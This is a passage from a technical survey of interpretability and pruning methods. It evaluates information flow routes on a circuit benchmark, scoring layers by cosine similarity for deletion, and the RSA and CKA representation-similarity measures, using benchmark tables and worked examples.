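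They then repeated the analysis on code, arithmetic and text in several languages. Some of the heads that scored highest on addition scored among the lowest on web pages. Mostly the same heads were active for addition and subtraction, but several were active for only one. The weights of some specialised heads also suggested which words they promote. One head that was active on code promotes words such as "return" and "function", and another promotes "iOS" and "Xcode".

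These observations support each other, but neither involves removing a head to see whether the model gets worse at predicting code. That experiment wouldn't require a counterfactual sentence, because zero, mean and optimal ablation can all measure a component's importance on ordinary text. General importance can therefore be tested by intervention too.

In Llama 2, nearly all the heads and MLP blocks in the middle layers had shares close to zero at the first period in a text. Ferrando and Voita report that this position functions for later tokens much like the marker that opens the text, and that the stream there passes through most layers almost unchanged. A share close to zero can mean that a component wrote almost nothing, or that it wrote an ordinary vector to a much longer stream. IFR can't distinguish the two, but ablating the component would show whether its output made a difference.

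### IFR on a benchmark of circuits

Mueller and colleagues included IFR in their benchmark, MIB, and classify it as non-causal. They chose four models, from GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, and four kinds of task:

- **IOI.** The counterfactual introduces a third name, as in the sentence about Sally.
- **Arithmetic.** The model adds or subtracts numbers of up to two digits, and the counterfactual uses different numbers.
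- **Multiple choice.** The prompt states the colour of an object and then asks for it, with four options. The counterfactual changes the order of the options or the symbols that label them.
- **ARC.** These are school science questions, divided into an easy and a harder set. The counterfactuals are like those for multiple choice.

They tested only models that do a task reasonably well, which left 11 combinations of model and task.

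Including IFR required adapting it to a graph of components. For an edge from component u to component v, the adapted version uses the output of u as zⱼ and the input of v as y. The resulting scores have two weaknesses that follow from the formula.

First, all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so the formula gives the same score to every edge from u to those heads, whether the edge goes to a query, key or value input. The scores can show how much u wrote to the stream but not which heads in a layer use what it wrote. This matters less in Ferrando and Voita's own graph, which only traces the vectors that formed each state of the stream.

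Second, the shares add up to 1 at every component, so they aren't comparable across the model. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has only one source of input, the token embeddings, so that source gets a share of 1 whether or not the head matters. With 12 heads and three inputs each, 36 edges get the highest possible score this way. Mueller and colleagues therefore started at the logits and repeatedly added the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit built so far, rather than keeping the highest-scoring edges in the whole model.

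The table shows the resulting CMD, where 0 is best. It includes EAP-IG with blended inputs, which did best overall, and EAP with average activations.

| Task | Model | IFR | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP with averages | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
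| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Multiple choice | Gemma-2 2B | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| ARC, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| ARC, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| ARC, harder | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

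IFR averages 0.61 across the 11 rows, compared with 0.07 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.72 for random circuits. It therefore closes less than a fifth of the gap between random circuits and the best method. Mueller and colleagues say that IFR does significantly better than random circuits in most cases, but it does better in eight rows, by only 0.02 or 0.03 in two of them, and worse in the other three.

IFR scored nearly the same on a second, private test set, except that its CMD on the harder ARC questions improved from 0.76 to 0.53. The apparent failure on that task may therefore not be reliable. The failure on IOI in Llama-3.1 was slightly worse on the private set, with a CMD of 0.89.

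On CPR, the other benchmark measure, IFR scored 0.09 on IOI in Llama-3.1, while random circuits scored 0.25 (higher is better). Circuits that recovered nothing at any size up to half of the edges would still score 0.25, so some of IFR's circuits must have had negative faithfulness, meaning that they favoured the right name even less than an empty circuit did.

On other tasks, IFR does better when measured by CPR, beating EAP with averages in seven of the 11 combinations. On arithmetic, for example, it scores 0.89 against 0.35. This advantage probably comes from how Mueller and colleagues selected the edges. They kept the edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD and those with the highest positive scores for CPR. Because IFR's scores are never negative, both rules give the same circuits for IFR but different ones for EAP.

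The CPR of any set of circuits is at least 1 minus its CMD. EAP with averages had a CMD of 0.07 on arithmetic, so the circuits behind that score would have a CPR of at least 0.93, which is higher than IFR's. By the same calculation, EAP with averages would have a higher CPR than IFR in all 11 combinations.

### A model with a known circuit

IFR's best result comes from a model whose circuit researchers already know. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer, with six layers of four heads each, to do IOI using a simplified circuit they had specified in advance. They could then check whether a method gave higher scores to the edges in that circuit.

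They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random edge from the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing should score about 0.5. IFR scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG-inputs and far above exact edge patching, which scored 0.28.

The tie with EAP-IG-inputs is evidence that closeness can help to find a circuit, but it is less impressive compared with the other methods. The version of EAP-IG that blends activations scored 0.81, and all three versions of plain EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Random scores averaged 0.44 over three attempts, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

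The win over exact patching is hard to interpret. Ranking the right edges well below chance suggests a systematic problem rather than ordinary noise, since turning that ranking upside down would give 0.72. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and that it measures each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are ablated together. In the three combinations of real models and tasks where they could run it, exact patching did better than IFR each time:

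| Task and model | IFR | Exact edge patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A known circuit has one advantage over CMD because it doesn't depend on how researchers ablate the remaining edges. But this was one small model, trained to contain a particular circuit, and ordinary training may arrange information differently.

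### Newer methods on the same benchmark

Other researchers have since improved on the benchmark's best scores without using closeness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from several versions of EAP and from a method that learns which edges to prune. Another team removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, because those edges helped on some examples and hurt on others. That team reached a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5.

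The competition also shows that interventions don't guarantee a good circuit. A third team measured the effect of removing whole paths from the input to the output. Its method scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but it scored 0.54 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, worse than IFR's 0.22. The method that removed unstable edges scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, only slightly better than IFR's 0.49 on the private test set.

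*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) claims the best results on the benchmark for a gradient method that accounts for interactions between components. The paper compares this method with IFR, among others.

### Is the benchmark fair to IFR?

The distinction between general and contrastive importance suggests a defence of IFR. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, the edges outside the circuit carry counterfactual activations, which on IOI already contain the information that a name should come next. Including edges that supply only this information does not improve a circuit's score, even if the model needs them for its answer. IFR is meant to include these edges, so they may fill a small circuit, such as one limited to 1% of GPT-2 small's edges, or about 325.

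The results for Llama-3.1 partly fit this explanation. The arithmetic counterfactual changes both numbers, so much of what the model uses should also differ between the two inputs, and IFR does best on this task (0.22). The IOI counterfactual changes only one name, and IFR does worst on that task (0.83). But the counterfactual can't fully explain the scores, because IFR scores 0.42 on IOI in GPT-2 small with the same kind of change.

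The defence also works better for small circuits than for large ones. Ferrando and Voita expect the important computations to form a small part of the model. If IFR found all of them, a circuit with half of the model's edges should contain both the task-specific computations and the general ones. But on IOI in Gemma-2, IFR has a CMD of 0.75, the score a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained more than half of the edges.

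The lack of counterfactual activations doesn't explain most of the gap either. EAP with averages doesn't use them, but it has a lower CMD than IFR in every row of the table, with an average of 0.19. It does have another advantage, because its gradients come from the logit difference between the right answer and the counterfactual one. Its scores therefore reflect the distinction the circuit has to preserve, whereas IFR doesn't use the output measure at all.

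The adaptation may be partly at fault, and the original method might do better. Ferrando and Voita trace routes for one prediction at a time, between particular token positions. Mueller and colleagues instead built one circuit for each task, with whole components as nodes, and used scores that don't distinguish between the heads in a layer as readers of information.

The existing results show that IFR is poor at finding what distinguishes two inputs, but they don't show how well it finds everything behind a prediction. A fairer test would run its routes as circuits and replace all other activations with zeros, averages or optimal constants. These remove much more of the general information that a counterfactual run supplies. If IFR finds everything the model uses, its circuits should compare much better with EAP's in this test. Optimal ablation would suit the test best, since it does the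 least damage beyond removing information.

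## How much a layer changes its input

The information flow routes method scores each vector added to the residual stream. A coarser method scores a whole layer (one attention block and one MLP block) by comparing the residual stream before and after it. If the two point in almost the same direction, the layer seems to have done little. Engineers use this score to choose which layers to delete when pruning a model to make it smaller or faster.

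### The cosine score

Let x be the stream entering a layer at one token position and f(x) everything the layer adds, so that x + f(x) leaves. The score is

1 − cos(x, x + f(x)),

averaged over the tokens of many texts. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The score is therefore 0 if the layer leaves the stream's direction unchanged and 1 if it turns the stream by a right angle.

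Scores can be tiny even when a layer writes a sizeable vector. If f(x) is at right angles to x and a tenth as long, the cosine is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995, and the score is 0.005. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers "idle" when their similarity to the neighbouring layer exceeds 95%, but a layer at that threshold can write a vector about a third as long as x. If f(x) points in the same direction as x, the score is 0 however long f(x) is.

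Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call the score Block Influence and use it to rank single layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, use the angle itself and compare streams that are n layers apart:

d = (1/π) arccos(cos(xₗ, xₗ₊ₙ)).

They measure it only at the last token, the only position that can attend to the whole text, and delete the run of n consecutive layers with the smallest d. Scoring a run as a unit can give a different result from scoring its layers separately. If one layer adds v to the residual stream and the next adds −v, each changes the stream's direction, but together they leave it unchanged. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly erase each other's outputs in several model families, so the choice of scoring method could matter in practice.

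### Why a small change suggests a removable layer

Deleting a layer removes its output from the residual stream and also changes the input to every later layer. In a model with many layers, removing one output would hardly change the final stream if the later layers' outputs stayed the same. Gromov and colleagues argue that the damage should still be small if the deleted layer barely changed the stream, because the next layer then receives almost the same input as before. They add that the effects cascade, so deleting an early layer should do more damage than deleting a late one.

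The first pruning results were encouraging. When Men and colleagues deleted the ten lowest-scoring of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers, the model's average over 13 benchmarks fell from 55.1 to 50.5. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 55.0 to 54.7 according to the paper's results table, or to 52.2 according to its text.

Removing layers that held 27% of Llama 2 7B's parameters lowered its score on MMLU, which requires choosing between given answers, only from 45.4 to 44.0. On XSum, which requires writing a summary, its score fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

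Cosine scores tend to be low in later layers, partly because the residual stream generally gets longer with depth, so adding a vector of a given length turns it less. The last layer is an exception. Gromov and colleagues found that runs of layers that included it had some of the largest distances in most of their models. Deleting it also does serious harm. In Llama 2 7B, Men and colleagues found that deleting it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 13.4, and that nearly all the damage came from losing its MLP block. They suggest that this block acts as part of the final step that turns the stream into token scores.

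Late layers tend to change their input little, so a simpler rule is to delete the deepest layers except the last. Gromov and colleagues compared this rule with their similarity method in Llama 2 70B. The simple rule did much worse before any further training, so the similarity score contains information beyond a layer's depth. After a little further training, which they call healing, the two methods performed nearly equally.

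### Attention blocks and MLP blocks

*What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun et al., 2024) applies the score separately to attention blocks and MLP blocks. For an MLP block, it compares the stream x with x + MLP(norm(x)), where norm is layer normalisation. Comparing x with the block's output alone would be misleading, because the model adds that output to x.

They ranked attention blocks, MLP blocks and whole layers separately and removed those with the lowest scores. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

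| Removed | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.2 | 70.3 | 73.9 |
| 8 attention blocks | 68.1 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| 8 MLP blocks | 61.9 | 53.4 | 72.5 |
| 8 whole layers | 60.7 | 58.6 | 67.7 |

Attention blocks generally had lower scores than MLP blocks, and removing them did less damage, so here the score agrees with the effect of removal. When He and colleagues ranked both kinds of block together, the first 14 blocks removed from Mistral 7B and the first 18 from Llama 2 13B were all attention blocks. At high pruning levels, this joint ranking did better than removing only one kind. With 31 blocks removed, Llama 2 13B kept 90% of its MMLU performance.

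But a low score does not guarantee that many blocks can be removed together. In Llama 3 8B, removing eight of the 32 attention blocks lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks only from 67.6 to 67.4, while removing 16 lowered it to 55.4. Mistral 7B also performed worse without eight MLP blocks than without eight whole layers, although each whole layer includes an MLP block. MLP blocks and whole layers were ranked separately, so the removed blocks may have come from different layers, or an attention block's output may hurt performance when the MLP block that normally follows it is missing.

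Part of the difference between attention and MLP blocks may have little to do with training. He, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in their updated study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, that attention blocks are already redundant in models with random weights. They attribute this partly to the small size of the vectors that attention blocks write. Because these models are untrained, their redundancy must come from the architecture and the starting weights.

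### A small change that decides the answer

The case for pruning by similarity assumes that later layers respond to a small change in their input with a small change in their output. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that this can fail completely. Take any small positive number ε and any set of distinct inputs with labels. They show that there is a transformer with at least three layers for which all of the following hold:

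- One of the middle layers has a cosine score of exactly ε, and every other layer scores higher.
- The full model labels every input correctly.
- Without that middle layer, the model labels every input incorrectly.

A simplified version of their construction has three coordinates and two possible answers, A and B. The model answers A if the first coordinate ends up larger than the second and B if the second is larger. The third coordinate doesn't affect the answer. The right answer is always A, but the stream starts at (0, 1, 0), which would give B. Layer 1 adds 100 to the third coordinate. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 multiplies the first coordinate by 101 and subtracts 100 from the third.

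| Layer | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Cosine score | Drop in A's lead if the layer is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 100) | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | 101 |
| 3 | (100, 0, −100) | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | 100 |

In the full model, A leads by 101 − 1 = 100. Without layer 2, the first coordinate is still 0 at layer 3, so multiplying it leaves it at 0. The stream ends at (0, 1, 0), and the model answers B.

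The example works because layer 3 amplifies layer 2's output. Increasing the first coordinate by 1 after layer 2 increases A's lead by 101. In the first-order formula (z − z′) · g, layer 2's output z is short, but g is large. The cosine score is computed before layer 3 acts, so it can't include this amplification.

The example also depends on a large value in a coordinate that the output doesn't use. Without the 100 in the third coordinate, layer 2 would turn the stream by 45 degrees and score 0.29. The 100 also gives layer 1 a score of 0.99, although deleting layer 1 doesn't change A's lead. Replacing 100 with a larger number can make layer 2's score arbitrarily small. Hinostroza and colleagues note that many unused coordinates with moderate values would work as well as one with a large value.

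To cover any set of labels, they treat each input as one token whose embedding already encodes the right answer. The second layer copies a faint version of that answer into the coordinates that determine the output. The third layer amplifies it and adds a faint signal for a wrong answer, which wins only if the second layer is missing. (If the number of labels is odd, one of them needs a small adjustment.)

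The proof shows that no cosine score, however low, guarantees that a layer is safe to delete. A similar construction could work against any score that uses only a layer's own input and output. But Hinostroza and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and the model memorises its answers, so the proof doesn't show how often training produces layers that score low but aren't safe to delete. They believe that both ingredients arise naturally in trained models, since much of what a model computes is irrelevant to any one task, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

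### Testing the score on trained models

Hinostroza and colleagues deleted layers one at a time from three 32-layer models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. They excluded the first two and last two layers as obvious outliers, leaving 28 per model. They measured accuracy on ten datasets: four collections of web text, code, instructions and mathematics, and six multiple-choice benchmarks.

They then compared each layer's cosine score with the change in accuracy from deleting that layer. The change is negative when deletion lowers accuracy, so a score that measures importance well should correlate negatively with it, and a perfect linear relationship would give −1. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. All three have the expected sign, but the score accounts for only about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy changes.

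The experiment's design may have lowered these correlations. It excluded the first and last layers, which often have high cosine scores and large effects, so including them would probably have strengthened the correlations. For the four text collections, Hinostroza and colleagues also computed the cosine scores on long sequences made by joining many texts, but measured accuracy on the texts separately.

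The cosine score also hardly changes between datasets, but the effect of deleting a layer can change greatly. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on the mathematics dataset but only about 1% on the code dataset. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on mathematics and lowered it by about 6% on code. These results suggest that the score does not capture differences between tasks. He and colleagues had found similar cosine scores across datasets, which suggested instead that some layers are unimportant for every task.

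Layer 16 of OLMo is the most striking example. It has a low cosine score, but deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% over the ten datasets, and to chance level on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC questions. The 66% is probably a share of accuracy above chance, since Hinostroza and colleagues define a layer's relevance as

1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (full accuracy − chance),

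counting any accuracy below chance as chance. If chance is 25% and deleting a layer lowers accuracy from 65% to 45%, its relevance is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5.

Layer 16 has been interpreted as a real case of amplification, but a low score with a large effect can have other causes. The score is an average over tokens, so it can hide a large change at a few positions, such as the last one, where the model produces its answer. Deleting a layer is a form of zero ablation, which can do damage beyond removing information. If layer 16 writes nearly the same vector for every input and later layers rely on it, replacing its output with an average might do far less harm than deleting it. Tracing the vector through the later layers and repeating the test with mean ablation would help separate these explanations.

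### Are 94% of the ranks wrong?

Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by cosine score and by the effect of deleting them, for each model and dataset. A layer's two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases, compared with the 96.4% (27 in 28) expected from a random ranking. Exact agreement is a strict standard, because a ranking that only swapped every neighbouring pair of layers would also get every rank wrong.

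The share of cases that were substantial errors, 53.6%, is a more useful figure. Hinostroza and colleagues mark these errors by colour in a chart but don't state the cutoff, and the comparison with chance depends on it. Random ranks would differ by more than five places 64.5% of the time and by more than seven places 53.6% of the time. The cosine score would therefore be somewhat better than chance with a cutoff of five, but no better with a cutoff of seven. The correlations are easier to interpret and indicate a weak relationship that varies between models.

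### Pruning by accuracy

Another method deletes the layers whose removal reduces accuracy the least. Hinostroza and colleagues compared this accuracy-based score with the cosine score by using each to remove 25% of Llama 3 8B. They tested the pruned models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, on which the full model averages 70.0%. The calibration data in the table are the texts or questions used to compute the scores.

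| Calibration data | Accuracy-based score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's training set, rescoring after every deletion | 67.5 | 59.5 |
| Each task's training set, scoring only once | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| A mixture of all eight training sets | 65.0 | 60.1 |
| General web text | 50.2 | 59.7 |

When the task is known, the accuracy-based score does much better, but almost all of its advantage comes from rescoring the remaining layers after each deletion. If it is computed only once, it beats the cosine score by less than one point on average. A layer's importance changes as others are deleted. In Mistral, layer 17 was moderately important for mathematics at first and became highly important after later layers were deleted. On that dataset, deleting eight layers according to their initial scores would have left an accuracy of 0.22, compared with 0.44 with rescoring. Rescoring makes little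 difference for the cosine score.

Intervening on layers doesn't guarantee a better choice of layers. Another method deletes each layer in turn and measures the increase in perplexity instead of the loss of accuracy. With each task's own training data and rescoring, it averaged 54.9, below the cosine score's 59.5. A gradient-based method, which estimates how much the loss would change without each weight, averaged 52.4. The accuracy-based score has the advantage of choosing layers by the same measure as the final test, although on separate questions.

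The choice of score can also affect conclusions about how models work. Gromov and colleagues found that pruning layers by similarity immediately lowered Llama 2 70B's performance on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (common sense). Its performance on MMLU stayed stable until they had removed many layers. They suggested that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

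When Hinostroza and colleagues used accuracy to choose which layers to prune from Llama 3 8B, the model still scored over 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed, and it lost little on GSM8K after two deletions. So the immediate damage came partly from the choice of layers. The method of deletion also contributed. Gromov and colleagues had removed one continuous run of layers, but when Hinostroza and colleagues used the cosine score to delete layers one at a time, HellaSwag scores declined less abruptly.

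Further training hides many of these differences. When 25% of Llama 3 8B was pruned and the model was then fine-tuned on each task, the accuracy-based method scored 60.5% and the cosine method 59.6%, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect accuracy. Even deleting layers at random gave competitive results. At 50% pruning, the choice of method mattered more, with scores of 42.2% for the accuracy-based method, 31.2% for cosine and 20.5% for random deletion. The test questions were used to choose when to stop training, so all these scores may be somewhat too high.

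### The case for the cosine score

The cosine score takes little compute. One forward pass per calibration text scores every layer, whereas the accuracy-based score needs a separate pass for each layer. Pruning 25% of Llama 3 8B took an average of 8.6 minutes with the cosine score and 4.6 hours with the accuracy-based one. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that removing half of Llama 3 70B with the accuracy-based score would take 1.1 to 8.5 days on two high-end processors, depending on the dataset.

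The cosine score also does well when the model is pruned for no particular task. Hinostroza and colleagues compared seven methods with general web text as the calibration data, and the cosine score gave the best average, though only by half a point. The accuracy-based score did worst. It measured how well the model predicts the last token of a web text, which is evidently a poor guide to which layers matter for answering questions. When they calibrated the accuracy-based score on a single benchmark instead, its average over all eight benchmarks ranged from 56.3 with PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 63.2 with ARC-Easy. The cosine score's average stayed near 60 whichever benchmark they used.

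*Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that the cosine score selects the same layers on different pre-training data. The paper uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, because dot products tend to be larger in deeper layers and Euclidean distances smaller in earlier ones, so either measure would partly reflect a layer's depth.

More elaborate measures of the residual stream don't necessarily lead to better pruning. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of how the stream builds up over a whole model. To check the measure, the paper ranks layers by how much it changes when each is removed, then skips layers in that order and records the perplexity. Block Influence gave a better ranking. This is only modest evidence for Block Influence, because the paper doesn't propose its measure for pruning. The test also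 concerns general text prediction, where the cosine score's insensitivity to the task matters least.

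## Similarity between representations and between learned features

The cosine score compares two vectors at a time, the stream before a layer and the stream after it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare whole sets of vectors. If two components process the same thousand sentences, each produces a thousand vectors, some close together and others far apart. RSA and CKA measure how similar the two arrangements are. Researchers use them to compare layers, models and brains, and sometimes take a high score as a sign that two components do the same job or that a component matters for a task.

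### Comparing how two components arrange inputs

RSA comes from neuroscience. To compare an attention head with a brain recording, a researcher can do the following:

1. Record the head's output for each of n inputs.
2. Compute the dissimilarity between every pair of outputs, for example as Dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), and put the results in an n × n table.
3. Make a second table, D′, from the brain's responses to the same inputs.
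4. Correlate the entries of the two tables, using each pair of inputs once.

*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls such a table a representational dissimilarity matrix. It is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so eight inputs give 28 separate values. Comparing these tables doesn't require the head and the brain to share any coordinates. *Representational geometry* points out that comparing their activity directly would require a rule for matching each recording site to a unit of the model, which is hard to establish.

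CKA starts from similarities instead. First, subtract from each coordinate its average over the inputs. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product between the vectors for inputs i and j in the first representation, and Lᵢⱼ the same dot product in the second. The most common version, linear CKA, is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with values from 0 to 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) contrasts CKA's dot products with the correlations and cosines that RSA uses. Because dot products depend on length, inputs with long vectors count for more in CKA.

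Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. CKA could match the corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier measures failed to do.

Rotating or reflecting a representation doesn't change its CKA score, because every dot product stays the same. Uniform scaling, such as doubling all the vectors, doesn't change the score either. The same is true of RSA if it uses cosines or ordinary distances. But some invertible linear maps, such as stretching only one coordinate, can change the CKA score.

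A similarity score that ignored all invertible linear maps would not work for wide layers. With 500 inputs and 768 coordinates, it would give the same result for any two representations in which the 500 vectors are linearly independent. Networks trained from different starting points also tend to share their largest directions of variation, which a score that ignored stretching would not detect. Kornblith and colleagues do acknowledge an argument for ignoring these maps, which is that the next layer can undo any of them by adjusting its weights, so the network's output stays the same.

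These are good reasons for giving large directions more weight when comparing two networks, but they don't show that large directions matter more to what a trained network computes.

### Similar arrangements with different effects

Suppose a component processes four sentences, each in English or German and each with "Mary" or "John" as the right answer. The first coordinate of its output is 3 or −3, depending on the language, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on the answer. A later component reads only the second coordinate. The table shows what happens if a researcher replaces the first component's outputs with each of four other sets of vectors. Here RSA correlates squared distances.

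| Replacement | CKA with the original | RSA with the original | Answer information the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only: (±3, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 | None |
| Answer only: (0, ±1) | 0.11 | −0.41 | Unchanged |
| Language shrunk to a third: (±1, ±1) | 0.78 | 0.59 | Unchanged |
| Coordinates swapped: (±1 for answer, ±3 for language) | 1 | 1 | None |

Language accounts for 90% of the variance, so both scores mainly compare how the two representations encode language. Both are close to 1 for the replacement that destroys the answer and low for the one that preserves it. Swapping the coordinates is a reflection, so both scores stay at 1, but the reader now receives the language instead of the answer.

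RSA and CKA describe how z in the first-order formula (z − z′) · g varies across inputs. Like the other similarity scores, they leave out g, which reflects how later components use z.

The third row also shows that two representations can contain the same information and still get a low score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists other changes that lower both CKA and RSA scores without changing the information, such as duplicating a feature or adding a redundant one. It notes that two networks can match exactly by its own definition without getting a high score. A CKA score also applies only to the inputs the researcher sampled.

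### Variance and computational role

Training can produce the same kind of imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP that had to classify two features of a string of binary inputs. One was easy, because it depended linearly on the inputs, and the other was hard and highly nonlinear. The network learned to classify both perfectly on new examples.

The researchers then examined the last hidden layer. The network computes both answers from this layer in the same way, using a linear classifier. The easy feature explained over 50% of the layer's variance, and the hard one only about 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one tended to respond more to the easy one.

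This imbalance made RSA misleading. The network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs, even though the networks trained on the easy tasks couldn't do the hard ones.

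Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.

Another part of the gap arises because a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" with different sets of internal boundaries, and no linear map turns one of the resulting representations into another. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different geometry. Lampinen and colleagues found that accounting for these alternatives explained part of the gap.

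The networks were mostly small and trained on artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, found that the biases also affect which features a model uses when it learns a new classification task. A feature with high variance may therefore be easier for later training to pick up. But once training is over, its importance depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

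The same effect might explain a result from the robot model GR00T N1.7. Wulff and Cangelosi found that reversing "left" and "right" hardly changed CKA but had some of the largest estimated causal effects. Direction may account for little of the variance in that model's layers, though this has not been tested.

### Similar streams that are not interchangeable

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether residual streams with high CKA can replace each other. They trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams instead of the usual one. Each layer reads a weighted mixture of the four streams and distributes its output among them, and the streams also mix between layers.

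The researchers compared the streams within each layer using CKA. In the middle layers, the similarity scores formed a checkerboard pattern, with streams 0 and 2 in one group and streams 1 and 3 in another. The groups were fully formed by layer 12 and faded towards the last layer.

To test a pair of streams, the researchers did the following at each layer:

1. Run the model normally, and save the streams and the weights that mix them.
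2. Set both streams to zero, keep the saved mixing weights, and measure how far the model's predictions move. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. Restore one of the two streams from the normal run and measure the divergence again.

The recovery is

1 − (divergence with one stream restored / divergence with both at zero).

For example, if restoring the stream reduces the divergence from 2.0 to 0.36, it has undone 82% of the damage. The table shows this recovery averaged over the layers.

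| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 (similar) | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 1 and 3 (similar) | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Streams 0 and 2 are largely interchangeable, but restoring stream 3 undoes 82.4% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 undoes only 66.6%. CKA is symmetric, so it could not have predicted which of streams 1 and 3 matters more. It also ignores uniform scaling, so two streams can get a perfect score even if one has much shorter vectors.

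CKA similarity may still reflect some shared function. If a pair's two recoveries add up to more than 100%, losing both streams generally does more damage than the separate losses combined, which would happen if each stream could partly compensate for the loss of the other. The sums are highest for the two similar pairs, at 155% for streams 0 and 2 and 149% for streams 1 and 3, compared with 138% to 144% for the other four. However, six pairs are too few to be sure, and the divergence from losing both streams need not equal the sum of the separate divergences even if neither stream compensates for the other.

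The recoveries are also averaged over all layers, while the groups were clearest in the middle ones, so part of the asymmetry may come from layers where the streams were less similar. The researchers used only zero ablation, which can cause damage beyond removing information. They tested only one model, which had an unusual architecture and limited knowledge. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed their check that the model could answer correctly.

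(Peng and colleagues describe CKA as invariant to invertible linear transformations, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it isn't. The recoveries don't depend on this point.)

### Heads that resemble brain activity

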